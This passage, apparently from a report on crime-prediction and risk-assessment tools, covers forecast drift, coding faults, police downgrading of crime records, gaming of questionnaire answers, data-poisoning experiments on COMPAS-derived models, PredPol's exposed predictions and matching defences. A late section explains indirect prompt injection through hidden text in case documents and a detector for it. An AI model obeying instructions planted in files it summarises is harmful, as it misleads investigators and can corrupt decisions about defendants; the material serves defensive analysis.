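Suppose a bail tool correctly estimates that defendants with a certain record have a 40% chance of missing court. The court then starts sending text-message reminders, and the true figure drops to 28%, but the tool's estimate stays at 40%. If judges impose strict conditions above 35%, these defendants will still get them, although their real risk is now well below the threshold. The AUC may not change if everyone's risk falls together. Logan Koepke and David Robinson, who study technology and criminal justice, call such outdated estimates "zombie predictions".

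Evidence from Chicago suggests that drift can be large over a generation. The sociologist Robert Sampson and three colleagues followed several groups of children born there in different years. In a 2023 study, they trained models on the older groups to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. The models overestimated how often the younger groups would be arrested, whatever type of model or set of facts the researchers used. Arrests had become less common, so a young man in the younger groups was less likely to be arrested than a man with the same background in the older groups had been at the same age.

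This makes the age of OxRec's data a concern, though it does not show that the tool had drifted. The Dutch recalibration used data on people from 2011 and 2012, and the service did not validate the tool again before the inspectorate's investigation. Nobody knows whether the corrected formula would have matched reoffending in 2025.

### Checks that would have caught the faults

The swapped formulas would have been the easiest fault to find. Before the launch, a tester could have entered two fictional people who differed only in whether they had been detained, and checked the results by hand against the published formulas. The software would have rated the detained person as the lower risk, when the formulas gave that person the higher risk.

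That test would have missed the six-month rule if the detained person had served only a short time. To catch it, the tester needs to try cases on both sides of the boundary, such as five months and seven months, and check which formula the program chooses and why. The tester also needs to repeat every test after each repair, because fixing one fault can expose another.

Comparing every number in the code with the published table would catch the wrong drug weight. Checking only the final scores could miss it, because at a true risk of 5%, the faulty weight gives about 4.7%, which still rounds to 5%. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect its mistakes, and that no single person or body was responsible for looking after the algorithms.

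Later reoffending data could also have revealed the swap. Suppose the average forecast for 1,000 detained people was 35%, but 400 of them reoffended. Chance alone would rarely move the total more than about 30 from the expected 350, so a gap of 50 should prompt an investigation. The service would have to check detained and non-detained people separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the combined total. OxRec also made one-year forecasts, so the first warning could have come after one year instead of two.

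Repeating the same comparison every year would detect drift. The service would then know that the percentages were no longer accurate, but not whether the cause was a change in crime, policing or supervision.

Testing whether the code matches the formula cannot show whether the formula is suitable. To check suitability, the service needed to validate OxRec on recent Dutch cases, using the questions as its officers asked them and handling missing factors as its software did. PATTERN needed both kinds of test. An independent programmer needed to rebuild the scores from the original records, and someone needed to compare predictions with outcomes for each group.

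In Rodríguez's case, the most useful check would have been to show him the completed form before the hearing and let someone other than the original assessor decide any dispute. If the answer remained in doubt, staff could have calculated the score both ways, so that the board knew whether the disagreement affected it.

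## Who has reason to manipulate a crime prediction, and has it happened?

The faults in OxRec and PATTERN were accidents, but other predictions may be wrong because someone wanted a particular result. Most people with a motive could manipulate a prediction without breaking into a computer, because police, assessors and the public supply the facts, and agencies and software companies set the rules.

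| Who | Possible motive | Point of access |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who record crimes | Better crime figures, or enough arrests to meet a target | The label on an incident, or the decision to file a report at all |
| Officials who complete assessments | Avoiding blame for a release, or getting someone into treatment | Answers that call for judgement |
| Agencies | Carrying out a policy | Thresholds, categories and recommendations |
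| Vendors | Winning and keeping contracts | Weights, choice of data and claims about accuracy |
| People being scored | Release, or lighter supervision | Their conduct and what they tell the assessor |
| Members of the public | Insurance money, a grudge, or more patrols | Reports to the police |

Most documented cases involve police crime figures. Officers generally wanted the published statistics to look better, and any change in a forecast was a side effect.

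### Crimes that vanish from the figures

In 1994 New York's police introduced Compstat, a system of regular meetings at which precinct commanders answer for their latest crime numbers. Many departments copied it. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, uses a simple model to explain why such a system can lead even conscientious officers to alter records. A long investigation may come to nothing, and until it succeeds a supervisor can't easily tell it from idleness. Let L be what the investigation is worth to an officer when nobody checks, p its chance of success, m the chance that a supervisor checks, and z the penalty for having nothing to show. With checks, the investigation is worth:

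L − (1 − p)mz

Suppose an investigation is worth L = 10 to an officer when there are no checks. Half of all investigations fail, the supervisor checks 60% of the time, and the penalty for a failure found by a check is 10. The expected penalty is therefore 3, which reduces the investigation's value to 7. An officer who values a quick minor arrest at 8 will make the arrest, but would have investigated without checks. Relabelling a felony as a misdemeanour is as quick and dependable as a minor arrest.

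*Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes a survey of retired senior New York police officers by the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman. The 323 who retired in 1995 or later recalled more pressure to downgrade serious crimes, about 1.4 points more on a ten-point scale, than the 166 who retired earlier. These memories don't prove that anyone changed a record, but an independent audit, commissioned by the department, later confirmed downgrading. Some commanders also went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints.

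Recording crimes as lesser offences can have serious consequences for victims. In 2002, New York police recorded a string of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as trespassing or other misdemeanours. Nobody noticed the pattern until the attacker confessed and a detective went back through the precinct's complaints. Software that searches for linked crimes would have relied on the same misleading labels.

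Downgrading a crime has much the same effect on a place-based forecast as not recording it. One Los Angeles officer told researchers in 2009 that he personally knew of colleagues recording burglaries as vandalism. In the earlier worked example of PredPol's formula, one recent burglary roughly doubled a box's expected rate, which would not have risen if an officer had recorded the burglary as vandalism. If only one commander hid burglaries, that commander's district would lose patrols to the others, but the ranking of boxes would hardly change if every commander hid the same share.

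Arrest quotas can push a person's risk score up. A former New York narcotics detective testified that his squad had fabricated drug charges against innocent people to meet its quotas. A pending charge raises a Public Safety Assessment score even if police fabricated it.

The officers were not trying to change what a model learned, so none of this is data poisoning in the strict sense. Known cases of deliberate poisoning come mainly from laboratory experiments.

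### Rape reports marked "unfounded"

National statistics usually don't show which crimes police have downgraded. Eckhouse found an exception in rape reports. Police can mark a report "unfounded" if they conclude that the crime did not happen, and FBI data record how often they do so. They can mark other crimes unfounded too, but the common and mistaken belief that women often invent rapes gives them a ready excuse for doing so with rape reports.

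Eckhouse compared about 40 large American cities before and after they adopted Compstat or a similar system, using data from 1990 to 2013. Adoption was associated with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the share of rapes marked unfounded, or about 28% of the average share of 6.8%. In the detailed results, the rise is 2.0 points without demographic controls and 1.6 with them.

Better record-keeping might have produced the same rise, so Eckhouse repeated the test on car theft and murder. Police have good reason to reject some car theft reports, since some owners file false ones to claim insurance. Neither crime showed a statistically significant change, which makes better record-keeping an unlikely explanation. But the method can't show which entries are false, and something else about rape investigations may have changed in the same years. It also doesn't count crimes that police downgraded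 or never recorded, so the total amount of manipulation could be much larger.

Adopting Compstat was also associated with at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offences per city each year. Even if all of these arrests were genuine, they gave thousands of people longer records that could be counted in a risk score.

### Did the models learn from false records?

Showing that falsified records corrupted a prediction requires evidence that the records went into the model and changed its output. The most widely cited study of the problem, *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), provides part of that evidence. It examined 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive systems while under government investigation or court-supervised reform for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, police data from the period of misconduct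 were available to train or inform the system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

"Available" is the important word. The nine are also not nine cases of falsification, because the researchers' term "dirty data" covers accurate records of unlawful or biased stops as well as planted evidence and massaged statistics. They describe three places in detail:

| Place | What investigators or courts found | Link to a predictive system |
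|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Unconstitutional force, and false or inaccurate officer reports that led to some wrongful arrests and convictions | The Strategic Subject List used arrest records from the same years |
| New Orleans | Unlawful stops and arrests, and sometimes fabricated evidence | A system from the company Palantir probably used the data, but secrecy prevented confirmation |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | Unconstitutional stops of Latino drivers, and irregular records | Four cities that used or tested predictive software shared data with the sheriff, but nothing shows that the software used his records |

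Chicago is the strongest case because the list's published inputs included several kinds of arrest. But Richardson and colleagues did not recalculate the scores without the questionable arrests, so nobody knows how many people scored too high because of them.

Misrecorded crimes do not necessarily distort predictions. Los Angeles police misrecorded 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and were already working with PredPol when the problem came to light in 2015. There is no evidence that the software used those records. The field trial in the city forecast burglary and vehicle crime, so the misrecorded assaults should not have affected those forecasts.

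### Washington, DC

The most prominent recent dispute concerns the Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C. In August 2025 President Trump took control of the force for 30 days, citing crime that local officials said was already falling. Federal prosecutors began investigating the department's crime statistics the same month.

Police commanders later told congressional investigators that superiors had pressured them, and many times instructed them, to downgrade offences to lesser categories that the department left out of its public daily figures. Their testimony appears in the *MPD Interim Report*, which the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority published in December 2025. The committee's Democrats issued a rebuttal, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said her office had found evidence of systematic alteration,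 according to the Washington Examiner's *DC inspector general opens investigation into police's crime reporting system*. But neither inquiry found grounds for criminal charges, AM 920 The Answer's *DC's inspector general is investigating police crime statistics* reported in January 2026.

The city's inspector general then examined the years 2015 to 2025 and reported on 28 July 2026 that he had found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of internal controls. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, traces the breakdown partly to the department's 2013 decision to dissolve an independent unit that reviewed crime reports. The inspector general did not report any fraud or intent, but this is limited reassurance because his staff examined policies, training and technology and did not recheck individual crime reports, according to The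 Washington Informer.

The department accepted all five of his recommendations. Its plans include a new data integrity office and tighter limits on who can use the records system, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Poor controls, old policies, and 'systemic breakdown'* (2026) reported that several senior officials have lost their jobs. In April, the House committee had demanded the police's own final memorandum on the affair and records of any disciplinary action.

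The commanders' accounts are good evidence that some downgrading was deliberate, but they do not show that the overall fall in crime was false, and nobody has published a count of the affected reports. Homicides, which are hard to hide, have dropped every year since 2023, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. The allegations concern published statistics, and no one has shown that the downgrading affected a crime forecast.

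### Can digit patterns reveal altered figures?

Auditors sometimes look for fraud in the last digits of numbers. In a large set of genuine counts, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits and avoid repeating digits.

Isaac applied this test to property crime in the three Los Angeles divisions that took part in the PredPol trial. Two months in Foothill and one in Southwest had suspicious digits, while North Hollywood had no such months during the trial. The digits became slightly less even in all three divisions when the software was introduced, but the change was not statistically significant. In North Hollywood, they grew less even after the trial ended. Isaac calls that trend significant at the 5% level, but his table shows significance only at the 10% level.

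Even the suspicious months may not be evidence of manipulation. The test assumes that the counts cover a wide range, but Isaac used counts for small reporting districts. Los Angeles has 1,135 of these, or roughly 54 per police division. During the trial, Foothill recorded about 170 target crimes a month, an average of three per reporting district. At that average, chance alone would make about 60% of the counts 1, 2 or 3. Isaac found that those digits made up more than half of Foothill's total and treated this as an anomaly. He counted a wider group of property crimes, so the average in his data was higher, but it may still have been too low for the test to work.

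The test is also poorly suited to finding relabelled crimes, and Isaac acknowledges that most known manipulation in Los Angeles consisted of downgrading violent crimes. If an officer relabels one burglary, the count changes from 47 to 46, but both numbers are still tallies of recorded crimes. Digit patterns might expose a commander who invents monthly totals. To find relabelled crimes, someone has to compare a sample of officers' written accounts with the labels, and preferably call the victims.

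### Changing the rule instead of the facts

Officials who complete a risk assessment can change a score more easily than a police officer can, because some questions have no factual answer. O'Leary (2025), in *Ideological Testing*, studied the LSI-R by taking its training course. The assessor must decide, for example, whether someone has a poor attitude towards their sentence, based on the interview, the person's manner and the file. Because honest assessors could disagree, a dishonest one would be hard to catch. O'Leary documents this discretion but not deliberate falsification.

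An agency can change thousands of results at once by moving the cutoffs between risk categories, without changing anyone's answers. The LSI-R's makers suggest calling a score of 24 to 33 "moderate", but agencies may set their own ranges, and Idaho updated its ranges in 2020. If an agency started the moderate range at 26, everyone with 24 or 25 points would drop a category. An agency can have good reasons to do this, such as new data on local reoffending.

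From about 2013, officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people facing deportation. The software rated each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release, or left the decision to a supervisor. In 2017 ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release, even for people it rated low risk, Reuters reported in 2018.

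Officers could still release people themselves, but the New York ICE office almost stopped doing so. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, it released about 47% of people it rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% over the next two years. The software may not have caused the drop, since the Trump administration had also ordered wider detention. In 2020 a federal judge told the office to decide each case individually.

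Nobody had to falsify a record to do this. The ratings of danger and flight risk could have stayed as accurate as before, so an auditor who checked only their AUC would have missed it. To notice it, the auditor would have had to compare the ratings with the recommendations.

### Vendors and callers

A vendor could adjust a model to please a customer or make its product look more accurate, but there appears to be no documented case of a vendor secretly altering predictions. Neglect is a better-supported concern, since Richardson and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that vendors independently checked the police records they used. Vendors may have a reason not to check, because they might then have to tell a paying customer that its data were false.

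Some members of the public make false crime reports. Eckhouse notes that invented car thefts are common enough for an insurance industry body to train police to recognise them. A single false report can affect a forecast that relies on recent crime. PredPol's formula, for example, would count a false burglary report the same as a real one. A shopkeeper who wanted more patrols nearby could exploit this, though no case of anyone doing so is known. They could also get much the same result honestly, by reporting every real incident while their neighbours reported few.

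### How one answer changes a category

The LSI-R has 54 items. Each one that counts as a risk factor adds a point, and three of them depend on the person's attitude to the sentence, to supervision and to crime. Suppose a man has 23 points from the other items and believes that his sentence is unfair. He could approach the interview in different ways:

| What he does | Other items | Attitude to sentence | Total | Category |
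|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the sentence is unfair | 23 | 1 | 24 | Moderate |
| Pretends to think it fair | 23 | 0 | 23 | Low-moderate |
| Finds a job, then says it is unfair | 22 | 1 | 23 | Low-moderate |

Pretending to accept his sentence has the same effect on an offender's score as finding work, but only the job might make him less likely to reoffend. An assessor can check the job with a payslip or a call to the employer, but no document can show what he really thinks of his sentence. A sceptical assessor might still give him a worse score because of his manner or something in the file.

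Defendants who know what to say can therefore lower their risk scores on the attitude items. If most learned to call their sentences fair, the item would mainly raise the scores of those who were candid or badly advised. O'Leary also objects to the item because many criticisms of the justice system are reasonable, Black adults are more likely to hold some of them, and there is little or no evidence that asking about them improves predictions.

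No one knows how often people slant their answers to the questionnaire, but they have an incentive to do the same at parole hearings. O'Leary cites research that found commissioners rewarded candidates for saying that prison had reformed them.

### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

Agencies and vendors often argue that they must keep a formula secret because people would otherwise game it. In a working draft, Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, reply that this danger is much narrower than its defenders suggest. They argue that disclosure can cause serious harm only if all of these conditions hold:

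- The recorded fact is a loose substitute for what officials really want to know.
- People can change the fact, or fake it.
- Doing so costs them less than a better result is worth.
- The change improves the score without making the person a better candidate for release.

Most facts in a risk score offer little room for manipulation, either because people can't change them or because changing them is what the authorities want. Nobody can change their age or undo an old conviction, so a prisoner can do little to manipulate a tool like Louisiana's TIGER, which relies mostly on fixed facts about the past. A man can give up drugs because the formula counts drug use, but then he has done what the authorities wanted.

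The attitude question meets all four conditions, but keeping it secret would do little to prevent gaming, because any defendant can guess that criticising the judge won't help. Cofone and Strandburg point out that when a factor is this obvious, only very detailed disclosure could make gaming worse. Telling the man in the example that he is one point above the threshold might have that effect. An agency could solve the problem more directly by dropping the question.

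Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on how often people manipulate real tools. It is also weaker for investigations than for bail or parole. A smuggler who knew which routes the Border Patrol's software flags could easily take a different road, and a burglar with tonight's patrol map could avoid the marked boxes. Even so, police could publish how a model works and how often it is wrong without releasing the current map or every travel pattern the software flags.

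The argument that secrecy prevents gaming tends to leave out the harm secrecy does, which Glenn Rodríguez experienced when he disputed an answer on his COMPAS form. Cofone and Strandburg add that officials may cite gaming to hide bias or avoid scrutiny. Publishing a formula gives defendants some chance to slant their answers, but it also makes it harder for an agency to remove a possible result without telling the people affected, as ICE did.

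## What have experiments shown about attacks on these models and defences against them?

In the documented cases, people manipulated crime records by ordinary means, such as relabelling a burglary. Computer scientists have instead studied attackers who work out which false records would most harm a model. Nearly all of this work used research models, so it shows what an attacker could achieve under favourable conditions, but not how often anyone tries.

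### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to worsen a model's predictions for everyone or to change them only for particular people. A "white-box" attacker knows the training data, the method and the fitted weights. A "black-box" attacker lacks the data and the weights, but can collect similar records and practise on a substitute model. Capability depends mostly on how many records the attacker can add or change. Studies rarely assume that an attacker controls more than 20% of the training data, because few attackers could.

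An attacker's knowledge of a model doesn't always match their ability to manipulate its data. A defendant can look up how the Public Safety Assessment assigns every point but can affect only the facts of his own case, while a records clerk may be able to edit thousands of files without knowing the formula.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Changes the records a model learns from | Filing false burglary reports before the next retraining |
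| Input manipulation | Changes the facts of one case | Deleting a missed court date |
| Theft of data | Copies records, predictions or the model itself | Reading tonight's patrol map |
| Loss of service | Makes the system unavailable | Locking court staff out of the scoring software |

*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes two kinds of theft that can be done without breaking into a database. In model stealing, someone submits many queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Model inversion recovers parts of the private training data. Nobody needs to steal the Public Safety Assessment, because the points it assigns are public, but a secret formula gives people a reason to try. Inversion is more worrying for a model trained on sensitive facts such as drug use.

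An outage does the most harm where officials need a score to act. Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment are not allowed to calculate its scores by hand, and a Louisiana prisoner cannot get parole without a low-risk rating.

### How a few false records move a line

Suppose an analyst wants to forecast burglaries from last year's count. Nine areas had one to nine burglaries last year, and each had the same number this year, so the best-fitting line is y = x. Someone then adds two false records of areas with no burglaries this year.

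| Records used | Fitted line | Forecast after 1 burglary | Forecast after 9 burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine genuine | y = x | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Plus two false ones with 5 last year | y = x − 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Plus two false ones with 9 last year | y = 2.3 + 0.32x | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Ordinary regression fits the line with the smallest total squared error, so a few very large misses can shift it a lot. False records in the middle of the data lower the whole line slightly, but at the edge they tilt it, and the forecast for the busiest area drops by more than 40%. The areas would still rank in the same order, so a patrol map based only on the ranking would not change. But if the department sent extra patrols wherever it expected at least six burglaries, no area would qualify any more.

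Real attacks use a computer to find the most damaging records. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on health, loan and house-price data. The health models predicted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. One model's predicted dose changed by about 75% for half the patients at a poisoning rate of 8%, and by about 139% for half of them at a rate of 20%.

### Poisoning models trained on the COMPAS dataset

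ProPublica's dataset of Broward County defendants became a standard test for attacks on fairness. Researchers trained their own classifiers on it to predict a new arrest within two years, then attacked those classifiers rather than the commercial COMPAS software. COMPAS doesn't learn from ProPublica's file, so the results don't show how easily someone could corrupt a COMPAS score.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, tested an attack using the records of 6,167 people. By adding false records to the training data, they tried to make favourable predictions rarer for a disadvantaged group and more common for an advantaged one, without an obvious loss of accuracy. The attack worked both with full access to the model and with access only to similar data (a black-box attack). The poisoned models wrongly flagged more people in the disadvantaged group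 and missed more reoffenders in the advantaged one, but the paper doesn't report the size of these changes. Accuracy fell modestly, although the black-box attack became erratic once the false records exceeded about 20%, and sometimes reduced accuracy enough to be noticeable.

Overall accuracy can hide this sort of damage because a minority contributes few of the cases, and because one kind of error can replace another. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 people, including a minority of 200, and is correct for 70% of both the minority and the majority. In the minority, 120 people will have no new arrest and 80 will. The model wrongly flags 36 of the 120 and misses 24 of the 80. After poisoning, it wrongly flags 60 and misses eight. The minority's false positive rate has risen from 30% to 50%, but the model's total mistakes have risen only from 300 to 308. Its overall accuracy has fallen from 70%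 to 69.2%, a change that would be easy to miss.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, found that an existing attack designed to reduce accuracy did so very well but had much less effect on the differences between men and women in the model's predictions. Their own attacks widened those differences. One of them, called anchoring, adds false records that closely resemble real people of the same sex but have the opposite outcome. The attacks kept the false records within the range that an anomaly detector would accept, so screening for odd-looking entries may not stop them.

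Mehrabi and colleagues suggest an unusual motive for an attack, which is to discredit a government model by making it look unfair. Opponents of risk scores would have little need to do this, because they can already point to many real disparities.

### How a fairness constraint can help an attacker

A developer who finds unequal error rates may retrain the model under a fairness constraint, which limits how far the rates can differ between groups. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed that this can make poisoning more effective. They trained models on about 2,100 of the Broward records and let an attacker add 10% more. In the version below, the attacker added only records of real defendants with their real outcomes, and chose them for the damage they would do. The gap is the difference between Black and white defendants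 on whichever of the two error rates differs more, measured on clean test data.

| Gap allowed in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.7% | 87.6% | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 6 points | 37 points |
| None | 87.4% | 71.6% | 7 points | 53 points |

The attack reduced accuracy more in every constrained model than in the unconstrained one. The stricter the constraint, the less accurate and the less fair the model was afterwards. When the attacker could also reverse the outcomes on the added records, accuracy under the one-point limit fell a little further, to 71.0%.

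The constraint helps the attacker because it makes a small group count for as much as a large one. Race and outcome divide the training data into four subgroups, and most of the roughly 210 added records went into the smallest, which had only about 150 people. An unconstrained model can get nearly all the added records wrong and still be accurate overall, since they are less than a tenth of the data. But if a constrained model got the 150 genuine records right and 210 added ones wrong, its error rate for that subgroup would be 58%, and it would have to make many more mistakes about the other racial group to match. Accuracy did fall most in the larger group.

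These figures probably exaggerate the danger. A model trained on the full dataset is right only about 67% of the time, so Chang and colleagues kept the 60% of records that were easiest to predict, to make the effect of an attack visible. That raised accuracy to about 94%, but it also reduced the smallest subgroup from about 16% of the records to 7%, which would have made it easier for an attack to overwhelm. Under the one-point limit, the same attack on a census dataset about income lowered accuracy only from 93.8% to 92.2%.

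The paper may also have swapped its racial labels. It describes the larger group as white, but that group's 52% rearrest rate is close to ProPublica's figure for Black defendants. A swap would not change the main result, because the attack depends on the size of the subgroups, but it would change which group was harmed.

*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) extended this approach to an attacker who can alter the recorded facts about people as well as choose or relabel records. Developers still have reason to use fairness constraints, which reduced the gap from 21 points to 6 or 7 on clean data, but they need to check the records of the smallest groups most carefully.

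### A stronger attack in 2025

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested a newer attack using the COMPAS dataset, a German credit dataset and data on drug use, grouping people by gender. They describe the attack as needing only a small fraction of false data, but their main comparison adds one false record for every genuine one. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for this attack and a version of Mehrabi and colleagues' random anchoring attack on the COMPAS data. The gap is again the larger difference in error rates, here between men and women.

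| Type of model | New attack: accuracy | New attack: gap | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.9 | +77.5 | −6.5 | +37.3 |
| Logistic regression | −28.1 | +77.0 | −13.4 | +66.5 |
| Decision tree | −30.6 | +77.5 | −1.7 | −3.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | −4.4 | +15.9 | −5.5 | +5.3 |

The new attack produced a far wider gap in most of these models, but it lowered accuracy so much that even a careless validation would reveal the loss. For logistic regression, the older attack reduced fairness nearly as much with half the loss of accuracy. Someone able to double the size of a court's database could presumably find an easier way to change a score.

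The most useful result is that a decision tree was vulnerable when Chan and Tong used that type of model to choose their false records. Solans and colleagues had found that their attack had less effect on decision trees and random forests, but they had designed it against logistic regression, so their finding offers little reassurance to Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Are retrained forecasts more exposed than fixed scores?

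*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* notes that poisoning is a particular concern when a model keeps learning from new data. By that argument, place-based forecasts are more exposed than the point scores courts use, which stay fixed. Police departments sent crime reports to PredPol through an automatic feed, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), so a false burglary report could affect the next forecast.

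Frequent updating does give attackers more opportunities, but it also limits how long a false record matters. In the earlier example of PredPol's formula, a new burglary report raises the expected rate in its box by 0.03 crimes a day, and this increase halves about every week. The report may also raise the box's background rate by up to 1/365, or about 0.003 crimes a day, until it drops out of the data a year later. To keep a box on the map, an attacker would have to go on filing false reports and risk being caught each time. An attacker can poison a fixed score only while its developers are choosing the weights, but the change could then affect every defendant for years. OxRec's wrong weight for drug problems, though accidental, went unnoticed for seven years.

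The false burglary is also not a clear case of poisoning. As an input, it directly raises the forecast for its own box, but it barely changes the values the model learns for burglary in general, because the program estimates those from all the crimes on the map.

Keeping a score's formula fixed does not protect it from false inputs. In the earlier Public Safety Assessment example, a clerk who deleted the pending theft charge would change that man's score, though no one else's, without touching the formula. An agency with a fixed score therefore has most to gain from checking individual files, while one that retrains its model on incoming reports also has to check the data used for retraining.

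None of the poisoning studies here documents an outsider corrupting a deployed police or court model, but this is weak evidence of safety because a poisoned forecast looks like any other wrong forecast. An agency that doesn't record outcomes, like the Dutch motorway team with its iTrechter hits, couldn't spot a sudden change in accuracy.

### PredPol's open files

The best-documented security failure in this field required no attack, because millions of predictions were stored online without protection. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) describes how Dhruv Mehrotra, then a data journalist at Gizmodo, found them. He had built a search engine for police records, and his first search, for "PredPol", returned a few Los Angeles police files in an Amazon cloud storage folder. When he altered the web addresses to see what else was there, he found the predictions,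 which covered about 70 jurisdictions.

The link came from the Los Angeles police's public website. The files the journalists downloaded on 31 January 2021 contained 7.4 million predictions going back to February 2018. Public access has since been blocked. The company dismissed the material as reports "found on the internet" but did not dispute that it was authentic.

One agency in the files, the sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, had refused to confirm that it used the software. Its attorney said that, hypothetically, he wouldn't want would-be criminals to outwit the software. Anyone who found the folder could have seen which boxes the software had chosen in the parish. It isn't known whether anyone else found it, and being able to read the predictions doesn't mean an intruder could have changed them.

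The leak also allowed the first independent analysis of the company's predictions across the country. A department could allow the same scrutiny more safely by publishing its predictions after a delay, when they would be of little use to a burglar.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Language models are vulnerable to a form of input manipulation that doesn't affect point scores. A model that summarises a case file receives both the file's contents and the user's request as text, and it may follow an instruction that somebody has planted in the file. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The instruction can be invisible to a human reader. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that the text a program extracts from a document can differ from what appears on the page, for instance because the document contains invisible text or a doctored font that displays different characters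 from those stored in the file.

There is good evidence that hidden text can change language models' decisions in other fields. *CrackedPDFs* cites studies of academic peer review in which it altered the models' scores, decisions and comments. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) found that instructions hidden in an exam file could change models' answers to simple multiple-choice questions. Neither paper tested police software, and newer models may be more resistant. But many documents in a criminal case, including letters of reference, seized files and messages from a suspect's phone, come from people with a strong interest in the result.

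*PhantomLint* (2025) points out that searching text for suspicious instructions inevitably raises false alarms, because the search can't tell a hidden instruction from a visible one. Such a search could flag a seized message that tells an accomplice to ignore the earlier plan, even though the message is ordinary evidence. The paper's detector, also called PhantomLint, looks for a mismatch between what a reader sees and what the model receives. It wrongly flagged about 0.09% of clean documents.

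Even a perfect detector of hidden text would miss a visible instruction on page 400 of a file that nobody reads to the end. Investigators can limit the damage by using the assistant's output only to locate material in the original documents, and basing their findings on those documents. The software can also prevent the model from changing records or scores.

### Matching defences to threats

| Threat | Defence | Main limit |
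|---|---|---|
| False training records | Provenance: a note of who entered each record, when, and from what source | A well-documented report can still be false |
| A few very damaging records | Robust fitting, which gives badly fitting records little or no influence | It may discard unusual but genuine cases |
| Secret changes to answers, code or thresholds | A change log that users cannot edit | Someone independent has to read it |
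| Theft or exposure | Access control | It doesn't stop people who need access for their work |
| Harm to one group | Independent test data, with error rates for each group | The test data may come from the same corrupted source |
| Loss of service | A backup, and a rule for deciding without a score | Staff may not have practised using them |

Access control would have protected PredPol's folder, and it was missing in Chicago, where any sworn officer could look up a score. It would not have stopped police from downgrading crimes, because entering records was their job. Provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, is more useful against that kind of manipulation. If an agency discovers that one squad invented drug charges, it can find that squad's records, remove them and retrain the model.

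Robust fitting can work even when no one knows who falsified the data. Jagielski and colleagues propose TRIM, which fits a line to part of the data, keeps the records closest to that line, refits, and repeats until the result settles. In the burglary example, the two false records at the edge are each 5.1 burglaries away from the tilted line, while the furthest genuine record is 3.9 away. Dropping the two furthest records restores the original line exactly. In their tests, TRIM's error was usually within 1% of the error of a model fitted to clean data.

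TRIM's mathematical guarantee is weaker than that. If the attacker adds one false record for every five genuine ones, the best solution TRIM could find for ordinary regression has an average squared error at most 1.25 times that of the clean model, on a subset containing 80% of the genuine records. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 20%, which in a criminal justice dataset might mostly describe people from one small group. TRIM may also miss the best solution, and it needs an estimate of how many records are false.

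*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a defence for regularly updated models, based on when each record arrived. In a simple version, an agency trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a majority vote of the last nine models. An attacker who adds false records in a single month can corrupt only one of the nine votes, however many records they add. This works only if the attacker can't backdate records, so the agency has to rely on the time the computer received a report, not the date an officer typed in. The voting also delays the response to real changes. If burglary moved to another district, five months would pass before most of the nine models had been trained on data showing the change. Wang and Feizi tested their method on news headlines, where a slow response does less harm than it would in directing patrols.

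Agencies might also train a shared model without pooling their records, which would let one corrupt participant harm all the others. *Fairis* (2026) proposes a general method for limiting how much any one participant can affect the shared model's fairness, but the method was not designed for crime prediction.

Testing a model on independent data offers the best chance of detecting an attack that other defences missed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the model with the one-point limit seemed to meet it on the poisoned training data, and the 37-point gap appeared only on clean records. An agency could build a clean test set from cases that different staff have checked against court files, and keep it away from anyone who can edit the training data.

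The test set also has to include enough people from each group. In the example where the minority's false positive rate rose from 30% to 50%, the test included 120 members of that minority with no new arrest. Chance alone would typically move their rate by about four percentage points, so the 20-point rise would stand out, but an attack that raised the rate to 35% could easily be mistaken for chance.

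## Do judges, parole boards and police officers correct the scores?

Agencies often answer doubts about a risk score by saying that it is only advice and that a person makes the decision. By this reasoning, an imperfect score is safe because a judge or officer who sees that it is wrong will override its recommendation.

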